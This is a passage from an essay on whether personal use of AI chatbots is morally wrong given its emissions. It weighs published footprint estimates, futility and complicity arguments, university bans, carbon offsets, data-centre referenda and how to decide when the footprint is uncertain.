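Kron also makes a unit error. To find each query's share of GPT-4's training emissions, he divides 10,000 tonnes of CO2e by 1.4 trillion queries and gets 0.000007 grams. The correct answer is 0.000007 kilograms, or 0.007 grams, which is a thousand times as much. The mistake hardly affects his main result, because he estimates that running a complex query of 30,000 tokens emits 13 grams. At his price, those emissions cost 36 cents, and the corrected share of training adds only about 0.02 cents.

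That 36 cents, which Kron rounds to 40 in his summary, is also much too high for an ordinary question. By his own estimate, a query of 1,000 tokens costs 1.2 cents. This kind of answer probably emits 0.14 grams today, which would cost about 0.4 cents at his price and 0.003 cents at $190 a tonne.

The choice of price can therefore affect the estimated damage more than the uncertainty about energy use does. For the person who asks 20 questions a day, the low and high estimates, 0.1 and 10 kilograms a year, differ by a factor of 100. Raising the price from $190 to $27,000 a tonne multiplies the damage by about 140. But the highest of the other prices in the table is only about eight times the lowest, so for anyone who accepts some discounting, better energy data would still help more. At $1,000 a tonne, even 10 kilograms a year causes only $10 of damage.

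Offsetting the emissions may cost far less than any of these estimates of the damage. In 2019 Cullity put the price at $10 to $15 a tonne. At that price, the developer could offset a year's use for $2 or $3. This would answer the argument from expected harm only if the offset reduced emissions by as much as the developer's use added, which buyers often can't check.

### Futility, and helping without making a difference

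In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson argues that while most of the world isn't cutting its emissions, nobody has to make large sacrifices to cut their own, because doing so would be futile. He imagines that an asteroid is about to destroy the earth. People could stop it by gathering in Kansas and firing ray guns together, but far too few will go. Each person who goes delays the end by a thousandth of a second, and Budolfson thinks nobody has to give up a week of their remaining life for that.

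Delaying the deaths of eight billion people by a thousandth of a second each would add about three months of human life in total. A trip to achieve this seems pointless because no one would notice the delay, but staying at home would be harder to defend if one child got all three months. Climate harm is more like the second case because it falls heavily on some people and misses others. Other people's failure to act doesn't reduce the harm one person does. An extra tonne of emissions probably does more damage in a world that keeps warming than in one that has stopped.

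Budolfson's principle is also narrower than his example suggests. It excuses people from doing something only if doing it would require a significant sacrifice and no significant reason based on welfare or rights supports doing it. If expected harm is such a reason, the principle doesn't apply. He says the principle doesn't excuse wasteful emissions, which people could avoid without a significant sacrifice.

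This has an odd result for AI. A developer who would lose much of her output without coding agents may have an excuse for emitting 200 kilograms, while someone who generates a joke picture that nobody wants has no excuse for emitting half a gram. I think this shows only that the second person needs another defence, such as the tiny size of the harm, because Budolfson's principle covers when people are excused, not when they have done wrong.

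Budolfson does think people may have political duties. He describes a stampede in which everyone has a button, and the whole crowd will stop safely once more than half of them press it. Anyone who stops alone will die, so each person should press the button and keep running. Likewise, he suggests, people should support good climate policy even if they needn't cut their own emissions. For a chatbot user, pressing the button could mean supporting rules on disclosure or clean power. But unlike a runner who stops alone, the user loses nothing by skipping a joke picture, so they can easily do that as well as support the rules.

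The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks people can have a reason to act even when their act makes no difference. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about a result as long as the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Suppose thousands of people can each add a pint of water to a cart bound for thousands of thirsty people. One pint shared among them all is too little for anyone to feel, but each pint helps until the cart is sure to have enough.

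Whether skipping an AI request could help depends on how the act is described. The world may well fail to limit climate damage partly because too few people cut their emissions, so skipping a request could help as one small cut among many. The world is much less likely to fail because too few people skipped chatbot questions, which account for under 1% of data centres' electricity. Nefsky's condition also doesn't measure how strong the reason is, so a person could have this kind of reason to skip a request and still have a much stronger reason to send it.

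### Could one request lead to another data centre?

A request causes emissions directly, through the electricity that chips use to process it, and indirectly, by adding to demand, which may lead companies to build more data centres and train larger models.

On the first route, making one fewer request may save less than the average energy per request. If the chips aren't fully used, they will draw a little less power. If the company is short of chips, it will probably use the freed capacity to serve someone else, and total energy use will hardly change. Wickham estimates the effect of one additional token, and so leaves out training and chip manufacturing. That is right for the electricity used now, but it omits the effect of demand on what companies build next.

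Companies add capacity in large steps, so the second route works much like Cullity's staircase. Suppose a company opens a new hall of servers each time its traffic grows by 100 million requests a day. Someone who starts sending 20 requests a day has a one-in-five-million chance of triggering a new hall. Each hall can handle 100 million requests a day, so the expected effect of her use is added capacity for 20 a day, the same number she sends. The threshold makes the effect uncertain but doesn't make it smaller on average.

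Chellappah makes a similar point about flying, in response to passengers who say that the plane would have gone anyway. Airlines keep profitable routes, so each ticket makes it slightly more likely that a route will continue.

Adding the new hall's electricity to the user's footprint would count it twice, because the hall will use it to answer requests like hers, which the footprint already includes. Demand also adds emissions from construction, hardware and training, which might roughly double the footprint, based on the earlier estimates of training's share. They could add more if companies expect growth to continue and build for next year's users as well as this year's. But even a tenfold increase would bring the footprint of someone who asks 20 questions a day to only 10 kilograms a year.

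How companies respond depends partly on how people pay. A $20-a-month subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand. Her extra messages cost the company money without adding revenue, so it might tighten its limits or switch her to a smaller model instead of adding capacity. Her decision to subscribe probably matters more than how often she uses the service. A customer like Wickham, who pays by the token, adds revenue with every request. Free users bring in little money directly, but companies can show investors how many they have as evidence of growth.

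Much of the current construction is for customers the companies don't have yet. A post in Interrupted Thoughts, a newsletter for educators, argues that the scale of investment won't change if a few consumers or schools stop using AI. This is probably mostly true for data centres opening in the next year or two, since developers ordered the equipment long ago and shortages of memory and turbines limit what they can build. It is less convincing for the 2030s. Investors will eventually compare their forecasts with the number of people who use and pay for AI, and a company with fewer customers will find it harder to raise money. One person's use has a tiny effect on how much it can raise.

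### Is personal use negligible?

Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, makes the fullest case that one person's use does little harm. He estimates that a prompt emits 0.28 grams of CO2 once he includes training, hardware, idle chips and the internet connection, twice the 0.14 grams assumed for the example users. An average American emits about 150,000 times as much every day. He calculates that going vegan saves as much as skipping a million prompts a year, and that not flying to Europe saves as much as skipping ten million. He argues that prompting carefully to save energy makes almost no difference.

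In a July interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley gives a more cautious estimate, that it would take something like 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise a person's emissions by 1%, presumably for a day. At 18 tons a year, that implies between 0.5 and 2.5 grams per prompt, two to nine times his earlier estimate. His conclusion still holds, because even at the high end, 20 prompts a day would add only 0.1% to an average American's emissions.

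One of his weaker supporting arguments is his reply to people who say that every bit matters. He says that a person's energy use varies so much from day to day that the prompts are too small to notice, like a penny a month in a household budget. But if a thief took a penny a month from every bank account in the country, the account holders wouldn't notice that either, and the money would still be gone. An effect too small to notice can still be a harm, especially if it is a small chance of something serious.

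He has a better reply to people who say that small amounts add up. He agrees that they do, but not to a larger share of the total. If chatbots make up a hundred-thousandth of each user's emissions, they probably make up about the same share of the world's, so anyone who wants a large reduction should look elsewhere. This is a good argument about where climate campaigners should spend their effort, but it doesn't show that a request does no harm.

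In the longer essay of the same name, Masley concedes that if language models were useless, no amount of emissions would be worth it and people should stop using them. He therefore accepts that emissions are a reason against use, though one that can be outweighed. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that people needn't worry about doing "any harm to the planet". His real disagreement with someone like Broome is about how strong the reason is, and for text chat the figures support Masley's view that it is weak.

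The same essay argues that OpenAI can't be using much more energy per customer than other services that cost $20 a month, or it would have to charge more. This limit is loose. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $20 buys 250 kilowatt-hours a month, or 3,000 a year, about six times what the developer uses. OpenAI could also keep its price at $20 while losing money, because investors can cover a loss for years.

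In *AI's environmental impact*, Taylor-Watt quotes Masley's bolder claim that AI's energy demand wouldn't noticeably change even if everyone gave up chatbots. The IEA's estimate supports him on the electricity that text chat uses directly, but his claim ignores the effect on investment. If hundreds of millions of people stopped using chatbots, companies would lose much of their evidence that the public wants AI, and they would probably build less.

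In *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, Innes (2026), who writes about AI and sustainability, accepts that the emissions from a single text prompt are "negligible" but objects when people use that fact to dismiss the total from billions of users. The August 2026 article multiplies the 2.5 billion prompts that ChatGPT handled each day in July 2025 by Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, which gives about 600 megawatt-hours a day, or as much as the households of a small city use. A year earlier, Innes had argued in *Times Higher Education* that academics should not feel guilty about their AI use and should demand accountability from developers.

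Innes's total is probably too low, because he multiplies a median by a number of prompts. But even that total shows how the harm can be serious overall while each user's share is negligible. At 600 megawatt-hours a day, annual use is about 219 gigawatt-hours. At 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, that produces about 88,000 tonnes of emissions. The damage is nearly $17 million at $190 a tonne, or about 20 deaths on Cullity's rough rate of one death per 4,500 tonnes. Divided among the 900 million weekly users Innes mentions, the damage is 2 cents each, and each user's chance of causing a death is about 1 in 45 million.

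Twenty deaths would be a good reason for OpenAI to buy cleaner power, or for a government to require it to. For one user, the relevant figure is still the 2 cents, because her quitting wouldn't prevent other users' emissions. If a year of answers is worth more than that to her, the expected harm isn't a strong enough reason for her to stop, however large the total becomes.

This reasoning covers text and images, but not every use of AI. Masley says he wouldn't use AI video, for environmental reasons. His comparisons also don't apply to a developer who runs coding agents all day and emits 200 times as much as the person who asks 20 questions. At $190 a tonne, her emissions do $38 of harm a year, which is easy to justify if the agents do useful work. But an agent left running on a task nobody needs does far more expected harm than an idle question to a chatbot.

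## Is it wrong to take part even if nothing changes?

Someone can accept that a year of her chatbot questions does only a few cents' worth of damage and still think she shouldn't ask them, because she wants no part in what the industry does. This is a complicity argument. She thinks taking part in a harmful practice is wrong even if her own part adds no harm, so better figures on energy use can't settle whether she is right.

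Other cases suggest that taking part can be wrong even if it changes nothing. Someone who accepts a stolen painting as a gift didn't cause the theft, but she benefits from it. Someone who joins the applause for a racist speech doesn't make the applause noticeably louder, but she endorses the speech and helps make such speeches normal. A chatbot user may be in a similar position. She knows that data centres add to climate change and sometimes pollute their neighbours' air, yet she uses the answers they produce and lets her colleagues see that she does.

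One explanation of why taking part might be wrong even if it changes nothing is Christopher Kutz's complicity principle, which the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht cites in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025). Under this principle, people are accountable for a harm they intentionally join in, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. Kutz's example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs made much difference, but every crew shares responsibility for the result. Chatbot users, however, don't have a common aim as the crews did, and someone asking for a recipe isn't trying to help burn gas in Tennessee.

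Another explanation is integrity. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do more damage. Williams thought that a moral theory on which George should simply accept leaves out the commitments he has built his life around. A climate campaigner might refuse to use AI for the same reason. But this reason depends on her commitments, so it doesn't show that someone without them should refuse too.

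A third explanation is fairness. If everyone has to keep within a fair share of emissions, someone who exceeds hers takes advantage of those who keep to theirs, even if her excess harms nobody. Suppose a fair share is two tonnes a year. The person who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day uses up 0.05% of her share that way, and for the developer, coding agents account for 10%. The average European emits nine tonnes, which is far over the limit with or without a chatbot. Fairness requires her to cut seven tonnes but doesn't rule out any particular use, so she could keep the chatbot and give up some flights.

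### Parfit's torturers

The best-known case of people doing terrible harm in tiny parts comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the New Statesman has retold it. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. In the first version, each torturer turns one victim's dial from one to 1,000, which puts that victim in agony. In the second, each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one notch. No victim can feel a single notch, but once all the torturers have pressed their buttons, all the victims are in agony. Each torturer could claim to have hurt nobody, but Parfit thinks each has plainly acted wrongly.

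Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers is often used against people who dismiss small contributions, but it supports the idea that taking part is wrong even if nothing changes less than it seems to. Each torturer used to turn one victim's dial a thousand notches and now turns a thousand victims' dials one notch each. If the notches cause the pain, each torturer does as much harm as before, spread over more victims. The harm from a chatbot user's emissions is also spread thinly, but it adds up to only a few cents of damage. The torturers also act only to cause pain, whereas a chatbot request may have a good purpose.

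Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but finds his three main arguments for this "highly questionable". One of them is that a pain can become slightly less bad without the sufferer noticing, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a pain is exactly as bad as it feels. This difficulty matters less for the climate, where the harm from emissions probably comes in noticeable jumps, such as an extra storm.

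Parfit had also argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. That argument would be much more useful to someone who objects to taking part, but Parfit (1988) withdrew it in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*. He had said others were mistaken to ignore what people do together, but in the draft he wrote, "I now believe that the mistake was mine".

One of the draft's examples shows how a group can act wrongly when no member does. Two people each choose A or B. The best result comes if both choose B, the second best if both choose A, and a mismatch is bad. If both choose A, they have together done worse than they could have, but neither chose wrongly given what the other did, because switching alone would have made things worse. Likewise, chatbot users might together be doing something they ought not to do, but it wouldn't follow that any one of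 them should stop. Parfit thought individuals should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, so each user still has to consider expected harm, which is tiny for a short text question.

### Demand, endorsement and example

*Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) is a blog post defending refusal, written by a programmer in academia who is "increasingly becoming the odd one out". The author argues that companies track usage, so every request shows them that people want the product, much as clicks show advertisers that their adverts work. Sharing AI-generated work is also a problem, because hiding its origin would deceive people and disclosing it signals endorsement. The author feels pressure from hearing so many colleagues describe how they use AI, and doesn't want to add to this "mass effect".

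Two of these points are about effects. If usage figures encourage investment, or one colleague's habit spreads to others, using AI does make a difference through other people's choices. This influence could matter more than the electricity a person's own use consumes. If a respected programmer's example led ten colleagues to use coding agents as heavily as she does, that might add two tonnes of emissions a year, ten times her own. But the argument then depends on how many people she influences, and most of the ten would probably have started anyway.

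Endorsement is the part of the objection that doesn't depend on the effects of using AI, but it does depend on what other people would reasonably take that use to mean. A private question to a chatbot endorses nothing, since nobody sees it. Few people think a driver who fills up with petrol is endorsing the oil company. A user can also criticise the industry openly while using its products. The blog post's reply is that nobody can attach a treatise on ethics to every disclosure. That is a fair point about shared code, but less so about someone whose colleagues know her views.

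The environment isn't the author's main reason for refusing. The post mentions "immense resource usage for training" in passing and focuses on companies forcing AI into every product. The author would probably refuse even a clean, freely shared model, because there is no intention behind the code it generates. Similarly, *Generative AI vegetarianism* (2026) lists nine reasons to avoid these tools and puts electricity and data centres last. Most of both arguments would still apply if the power were cleaner.

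### Would complicity justify a university ban?

De Fine Licht gives the most careful treatment of these arguments, asking whether a single university has strong moral reasons to ban or heavily restrict students' use of generative AI. He reports that more than 27% of leading American research universities already discourage it. He considers exploited labour and privacy as well as the environment, and separates arguments about the difference a university makes from arguments about what it takes part in.

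His main point about whether one university can make a difference is that companies build general-purpose models for everyone, so its withdrawal won't reduce how much they train. He adds that a ban may not even reduce use, because students may keep using AI in secret. He concludes that a university's contribution to the risk of climate harm is "effectively zero".

That goes slightly too far. Garland and Heneghan's model of a university with 20,000 students implied about 8 tonnes of CO2e a year from AI use. At $190 a tonne, the damage is about $1,500 a year, or less than eight cents per student. De Fine Licht also repeats the claim that AI emits 130 to 2,900 times less than a person doing the same task, which counts emissions from the person's food and heating as part of writing a page. His conclusion still holds after both corrections, because $1,500 of damage is a poor reason to take a useful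 tool away from 20,000 people.

He then raises several objections to the complicity argument. The harms aren't essential to the technology, because a company could run its models on clean power and treat its workers decently. A university could use tools built on openly available models, which are further removed from any original wrongdoing, and on some theories this distance reduces the moral taint. A university's responsibilities also depend on its mission, and it might do better to teach students to use AI sensibly while pressing suppliers to improve.

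The first objection is the most important for the environmental case. Changing the electricity supplier could remove much of AI's environmental harm, whereas the harm of slavery is inherent in the practice. Complicity is therefore a better argument against particular companies than against AI in general. Someone appalled by the gas turbines in Memphis has a stronger reason to avoid the company that installed them than to avoid a competitor with cleaner power, if she can find out how each company gets its electricity.

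### Does the principle prove too much?

De Fine Licht's last objection is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a principle must be wrong because it has absurd consequences. In outline:

1. Suppose a university must ban or heavily restrict anything that makes it complicit in environmental damage or exploitation.
2. The mining and manufacture behind ordinary computers involve both.
3. The university must therefore ban computers, which would make most of its teaching and research impossible.

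This refutes the principle in the first step, but few defenders of the complicity argument need one so strict. De Fine Licht's formulation of the case for restriction ends with a "strong pro tanto reason", which leaves room for exceptions. It isn't absurd to say that a university has such a reason to avoid computers. That reason would explain why it should keep its laptops longer and ask suppliers where the cobalt came from. The university can still justify using computers because it could hardly function without them, but making a joke picture with AI has no comparable defence.

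*Why I don't use generative AI* concedes in a footnote that its author consumes chocolate, coffee and cod despite thinking it unethical. Avoiding one harmful product but not another doesn't show that the first is harmless, even if an opponent could call it hypocrisy, and someone who can't avoid every harmful product has to start with some of them.

The objection does show that complicity must come in degrees. A bank clerk who knowingly launders a gang's money is more complicit than the café owner who sells its members coffee. The degree presumably depends on how bad the practice is and how closely the act is tied to it. A customer who pays a company to run agents all day is more closely tied to its power stations than someone who reads an AI summary she never asked for. What a person would lose by abstaining can justify taking part, but it doesn't make the connection any weaker.

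If complicity comes in degrees, however, the amounts matter again. A return flight between San Francisco and New York emits roughly 740 kilograms, as much as asking a chatbot 20 questions a day for 740 years. If being more involved in emissions makes someone more complicit, an academic who flies to conferences but refuses to use a chatbot has her priorities wrong. A defender of her refusal could reply that complicity depends on attitude and symbolism rather than the amount emitted, but would then have to explain why using a chatbot symbolises indifference to the climate if flying doesn't.

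Bowman tries to avoid weighing amounts at all. In his March 2026 essay, he sets out his ethical framework before judging anything, as he thinks critics of AI should. He rejects utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce the greatest total benefit, because he thinks it exists to justify harm. He holds that harm is bad, that no amount of pleasure outweighs it, and that people must avoid an act that causes foreseeable harm whenever a harmless alternative exists. If every option causes harm, he considers none of them unethical.

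Bowman thinks the argument from resources fails even by this strict standard. Using electricity isn't harmful in itself, its source varies, and the consequences of one person's use are too uncertain to create an obligation. He argues instead that the AI industry installs dirty generators and takes scarce water because it is powerful enough to do so, and that people therefore have a duty to deny it power. He doubts that merely using a model gives the industry power, because investors fund it and many subscriptions lose money. He largely refuses to pay for models, though he has spent $10 on experiments and uses professional models that he gets free through his university.

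His framework makes his conclusion unstable. In an addendum he calls it "pretty compelling" that usage data may support further investment and so increase the industry's power. Since he also holds that causing any harm, however small, is unethical, nearly all optional use of commercial models would seem to be unethical. So would many other things, such as leaving a light on where the grid burns gas. He could reply that almost every alternative also causes some harm, but then his framework offers no way to choose among them. Either way, he needs to compare larger and smaller harms, which he has ruled out.

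His argument about power does not depend on the rest of the framework. It gives people a reason to oppose what companies do with their power, and avoiding chatbots is only one way to do that.

### Refusing, and asking whether to refuse

Complicity may justify discussing whether to use generative AI, even if it doesn't justify a ban. In *AI is here to stay*, Mitchell-Yellin (2024), an ethicist who directs a teaching centre, complains that universities teach people how to use AI responsibly but skip the question of whether to use it. He found that the generative AI pages of the universities of Michigan and Texas didn't mention environmental impact, although both universities call climate change one of humanity's greatest challenges. Cornell's page mentioned environmental impact only briefly before turning to privacy and accuracy.

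He compares this with eating meat. People will go on doing it, but it would be strange if every discussion of its ethics were about how to do it responsibly. He isn't asking every university to ban AI, and he accepts that some uses may be worth their emissions, so his proposal is compatible with de Fine Licht's conclusion. Nor does the inconsistency he describes depend on the size of the footprint. A university that has publicly committed to cutting emissions ought to be able to explain why it bought a new service that adds to them, even if the explanation is that the addition is small.

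Others want universities to resist more actively. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, compares the AI industry's influence with that of the tobacco and oil companies, whose reasoning academics once accepted too readily. Radboud University's statement about their work quotes the objection that "universities are not tech companies" and needn't follow industry trends. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the environmental harm is large enough to justify abstaining.

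Some organised groups ask only that people be allowed to refuse AI. In March 2026 CCCC, the main American association of college writing teachers, passed a resolution affirming that students and teachers may refuse to use generative AI in the writing classroom (*2026 Resolutions*, 2026). Its many grounds include environmental impact, academic freedom and exploited labour. The association also asks teachers who use AI to offer assignments that don't need it. In *The Right to Refuse AI*, Da Ros (2026) argues for a similar legal right, with environmental protection as one of its three bases.

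A right to refuse is much easier to defend than a duty to refuse. A country can excuse pacifists from military service without deciding that its soldiers are doing wrong, and a teacher can give a student another assignment without agreeing that chatbots harm the planet. People can also invoke only their own conscience, and a colleague may conscientiously reach the opposite view, as the title of Bucknell University's *Conscience Is Not One-Sided* indicates.

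Some people who share the worries behind refusal still argue against it. In *The Dead End of Digital Conscientious Objection*, Labourdette (2025) responds to a group of Toulouse researchers who had declared themselves objectors. He finds their resistance healthy but thinks people gain more power over a technology by using it critically. Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* adds that moral pressure alone has never stopped a useful and widely adopted technology, such as the car. That may well be true, but cars became cleaner and safer after public pressure led to laws.

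### Do personal footprints distract from companies?

This suggests a more serious charge, that worrying about personal use helps the companies. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, point to the habit of reporting AI's energy use per query, and to the fuss over electricity wasted on thanking chatbots. Both make a structural problem look like a matter of personal behavior. Meanwhile, the companies design chatbots to suggest follow-up questions and keep people using them.

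Maitra and colleagues say that studies of the climate debate often find that talk of personal virtue crowds out talk of policy, because the public has limited attention. They want the focus to be on measuring harms, corporate transparency, cleaner data centres and stronger regulation. If they are right, Masley's reassurance about the tiny environmental impact of a prompt adds to the problem, because it keeps attention on the individual user, as does the guilt he is trying to relieve.

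But attention in public debate is different from one person's time and effort. Someone who skips a pointless AI request has no less time to write to a politician. *Generative AI vegetarianism* openly combines personal refusal with political criticism. Its author turns off every AI feature possible, tells readers to "criticize systems, not people", and promises much stronger opinions about any government department that adopts AI at scale. Maitra and colleagues would not object to this, because they value people who refuse voluntarily and object to expecting it of everyone.

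A campaigner who abstains may also be more believable, as long as she doesn't put people off by shaming them. But someone who gives up ChatGPT may feel she has done her part and do nothing else. A text user's abstinence saves so little that this would leave the climate worse off.

Blaming companies can also become an excuse. *The environmental impact of ICT* applies Pierre Peyretou's "inaction triangle" to AI. Citizens blame the technology companies, the companies reply that they are giving customers what they want, and politicians say they are following citizens' wishes. Nothing changes because each group can, with some justification, hold another responsible.

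Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, offers an answer based on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops. In Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for it. But this responsibility is to change the system in future, and it is greater for those with more power. Buddeberg adds that the duty doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. On this view, a chatbot user would owe some effort towards cleaner and more open data centres, a university would owe more, and Google far more.

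This seems to me the most defensible version of complicity. It explains why a user is more than a bystander even if her requests do little damage, and it doesn't require her to stop. Its weakness is vagueness, because everyone takes part in many unjust systems and nobody can work to change them all. People also need a way to act on such a duty. In the survey *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), many participants gave users and the public some responsibility for AI's harms, but the paper warns against assigning "responsibility without power".

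### What people can do together

De Fine Licht points out that universities have more power together than separately. They are valuable customers, AI companies recruit their graduates, and the companies care what students think of them. A group of universities could refuse to sign contracts unless the supplier discloses its average energy use for each kind of task, or runs their requests in data centres supplied with clean electricity. The amount of electricity they use wouldn't give them this leverage, since a hundred universities like the one Garland and Heneghan modelled would use about 1,700 megawatt-hours a year, roughly what Innes estimated ChatGPT used in three days. But the figures one large customer obtains can help every other customer, especially if its contract lets it publish them.

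Voters went further in the American elections of November 2026, which included 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Eight towns in Maine approved bans, and North Berwick's is permanent (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). Some votes had less force, such as the advisory referendum in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% of voters opposed letting the city council approve AI data centres.

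*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and connects the results to years of work by Black environmental organisers. Climate change was not the main theme of these votes, which mostly concerned harms that the people affected can vote on directly.

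A local ban protects the neighbours, but it may do little for the climate. The developer can build in the next county, perhaps in a poorer town less able to object, and total emissions will fall only if so many places refuse that building becomes slower or more expensive. Residents who vote against a data centre but keep using chatbots are also asking some other town to live beside one. That is a problem of fairness, though a town could avoid it by allowing the data centre with conditions on noise, water and power.

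The political effects reach beyond the towns that voted. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes how Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro moved from general support for data centres to an executive order restricting them after his opponent called him too friendly to technology firms. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott endorsed an audit of data centre development. One person giving up chatbots could not have achieved either. These are promises and procedures so far, and their effect on emissions will depend on what the rules require.

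### Can a university pay to undo its part?

De Fine Licht suggests that instead of banning AI, a university could offset its AI emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere, such as through tree planting or renewable energy. At the $10 to $15 a tonne that Cullity gave in 2019, offsetting 8 tonnes would cost at most $120 a year.

The low price is one reason for suspicion. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the buyer's money. If a landowner sells credits for preserving a forest he never meant to cut down, the buyer has paid for nothing. Even if he had meant to cut it down, loggers may clear another forest to meet the same demand, or a fire may release the carbon 20 years later, while much of the CO2 from the data centre stays in the air for centuries. The seller earns more by exaggerating the saving and the buyer gets a cheaper tonne, so neither has much reason to check. Paying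 a company to remove CO2 and store it permanently would avoid most of these problems, but at $1,000 a tonne the same 8 tonnes would cost $8,000.

Offsetting also faces a moral objection. A man who joined Parfit's torturers and then paid for another victim's medical treatment would still have tortured people. But if the university really does remove a tonne for each tonne it emits, and does so promptly, its AI use adds nothing to climate change and there is no victim to compensate.

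Even good offsets are a weaker answer to the objection about complicity. Someone who objects to supporting an industry that hides its emissions or pollutes its neighbours can point out that the university is still paying it. The money might do more good if the university spent it on joining other universities to negotiate better contracts. If the university does buy offsets, it should also publish how it estimated its emissions, since its suppliers haven't given it the figures needed to work out how many tonnes to buy.

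## How should one act when the footprint is uncertain?

A university that wants to offset its AI emissions doesn't know how many tonnes to buy, and a person deciding whether to use a chatbot doesn't know its footprint either. But even poor evidence limits how large the footprint could be, and for some users no figure within those limits would change what they ought to do. It therefore makes no sense to treat the footprint as zero until somebody measures it, as some people do, or to assume the worst on the grounds that a company with nothing to hide would publish its data.

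### Odds, no odds and withheld data

A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but does know the odds. Decision theorists call this risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes it from uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but can't assign them precise probabilities, and from ignorance, in which they don't know all the possible outcomes. The companies that first sold CFCs as refrigerants acted in ignorance, because nobody had thought about the effect on the ozone layer.

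A chatbot user mostly faces uncertainty. She knows that a short answer probably takes between 0.16 and 0.99 Wh, but nobody can tell her the odds that hers takes more than 0.5. Still, Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, holds that people are almost never completely ignorant, and that rough judgments of likelihood deserve some weight. In his example, the evidence might justify thinking that a plan to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight would make a climate catastrophe less likely, even if nobody could say by how much. Similarly, a chatbot user can reasonably think that 0.3 Wh is more likely than 3 Wh, because Google's measurement and outsiders' calculations roughly agree.

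Much of the uncertainty about AI's footprint is also unusual because AI companies could easily remove it. Nobody knows exactly how much the planet will warm, and finding out may take decades, but OpenAI could presumably work out its energy use per request from its own meters and logs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. IBM and Writer disclosed the energy and water they used for final training runs, so the others could do the same.

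A customer might infer that companies that don't publish their footprint have a high one, since a company with a low one would advertise it. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) gives this some support, citing *Guardian* reports that American technology firms lobbied the European Union to keep data centres' emissions secret and that Amazon discussed how to hide its full water use.

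But companies may also keep a low figure secret if publishing it would help competitors work out how they run their models. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting method for businesses, argues that better data have usually lowered estimates of AI's emissions. For example, when Google researchers used the company's own data on its chips, buildings and power supply, they put the emissions from training a model 88 times lower than an earlier outside estimate. A company's silence is therefore only weak evidence that its figure is high. Silence also does harm whether the true figure is high or low, because people repeat rough estimates until others mistake them for measurements, as *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) complains.

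### An unmeasured cost still has limits

The footprint is above zero because chips draw power to process each request, and it has an upper limit because all the requests together can't use more electricity than the data centres that process them.

AI-focused data centres used less than 155 TWh in 2025. If all of that electricity, including the share for training, video and business uses, were attributed to the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, each would account for about 170 kWh a year, or 69 kilograms of CO2e at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. These data centres are growing quickly, so the same calculation for 2026 might give 100 kilograms. This is an upper limit on the average, and a heavy user could exceed it, but it rules out the possibility that an ordinary user is unknowingly emitting tonnes.

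Spending gives another rough check. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives the example of a hypothetical company that pays $100,000 a year for access to a leading model. Spending alone gives an estimate of 13.4 tonnes of CO2e. Counting the tokens lowers it to between 3.7 and 5.4 tonnes, and adding the provider's own figures lowers it to between 3.2 and 4.5. The first estimate is too high because the company uses an expensive model, so each dollar buys less electricity than average. A spending-based estimate could also be too low if the provider sells below cost. At the spending-only rate, a $20-a-month subscription comes to about 32 kilograms a year.

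### Averages, worst cases and regret

Someone who wants to minimise expected harm needs the mean of the possible emissions, not the most likely figure. Suppose the person who asks 20 questions a day thinks there is a 90% chance that she emits 1 kilogram a year, a 9% chance that she emits 10, and a 1% chance that she emits 100. Her expected emissions are 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8 kilograms. The evidence gives little reason to expect the 100-kilogram case, but that case adds more to the expected total than either of the others. At $190 a tonne, including the two unlikely cases raises the expected damage from 19 cents to 53 cents a year.

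She may object that she made these probabilities up. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two reasons for giving bad outcomes more weight than this calculation does. One is ambiguity aversion, which means that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the odds were against them. The other is risk avoidance, which means paying more attention to worse outcomes even when the odds are known. An ambiguity-averse user might assume she emits 10 kilograms, the worst case the evidence supports. The damage would be $1.90 a year.

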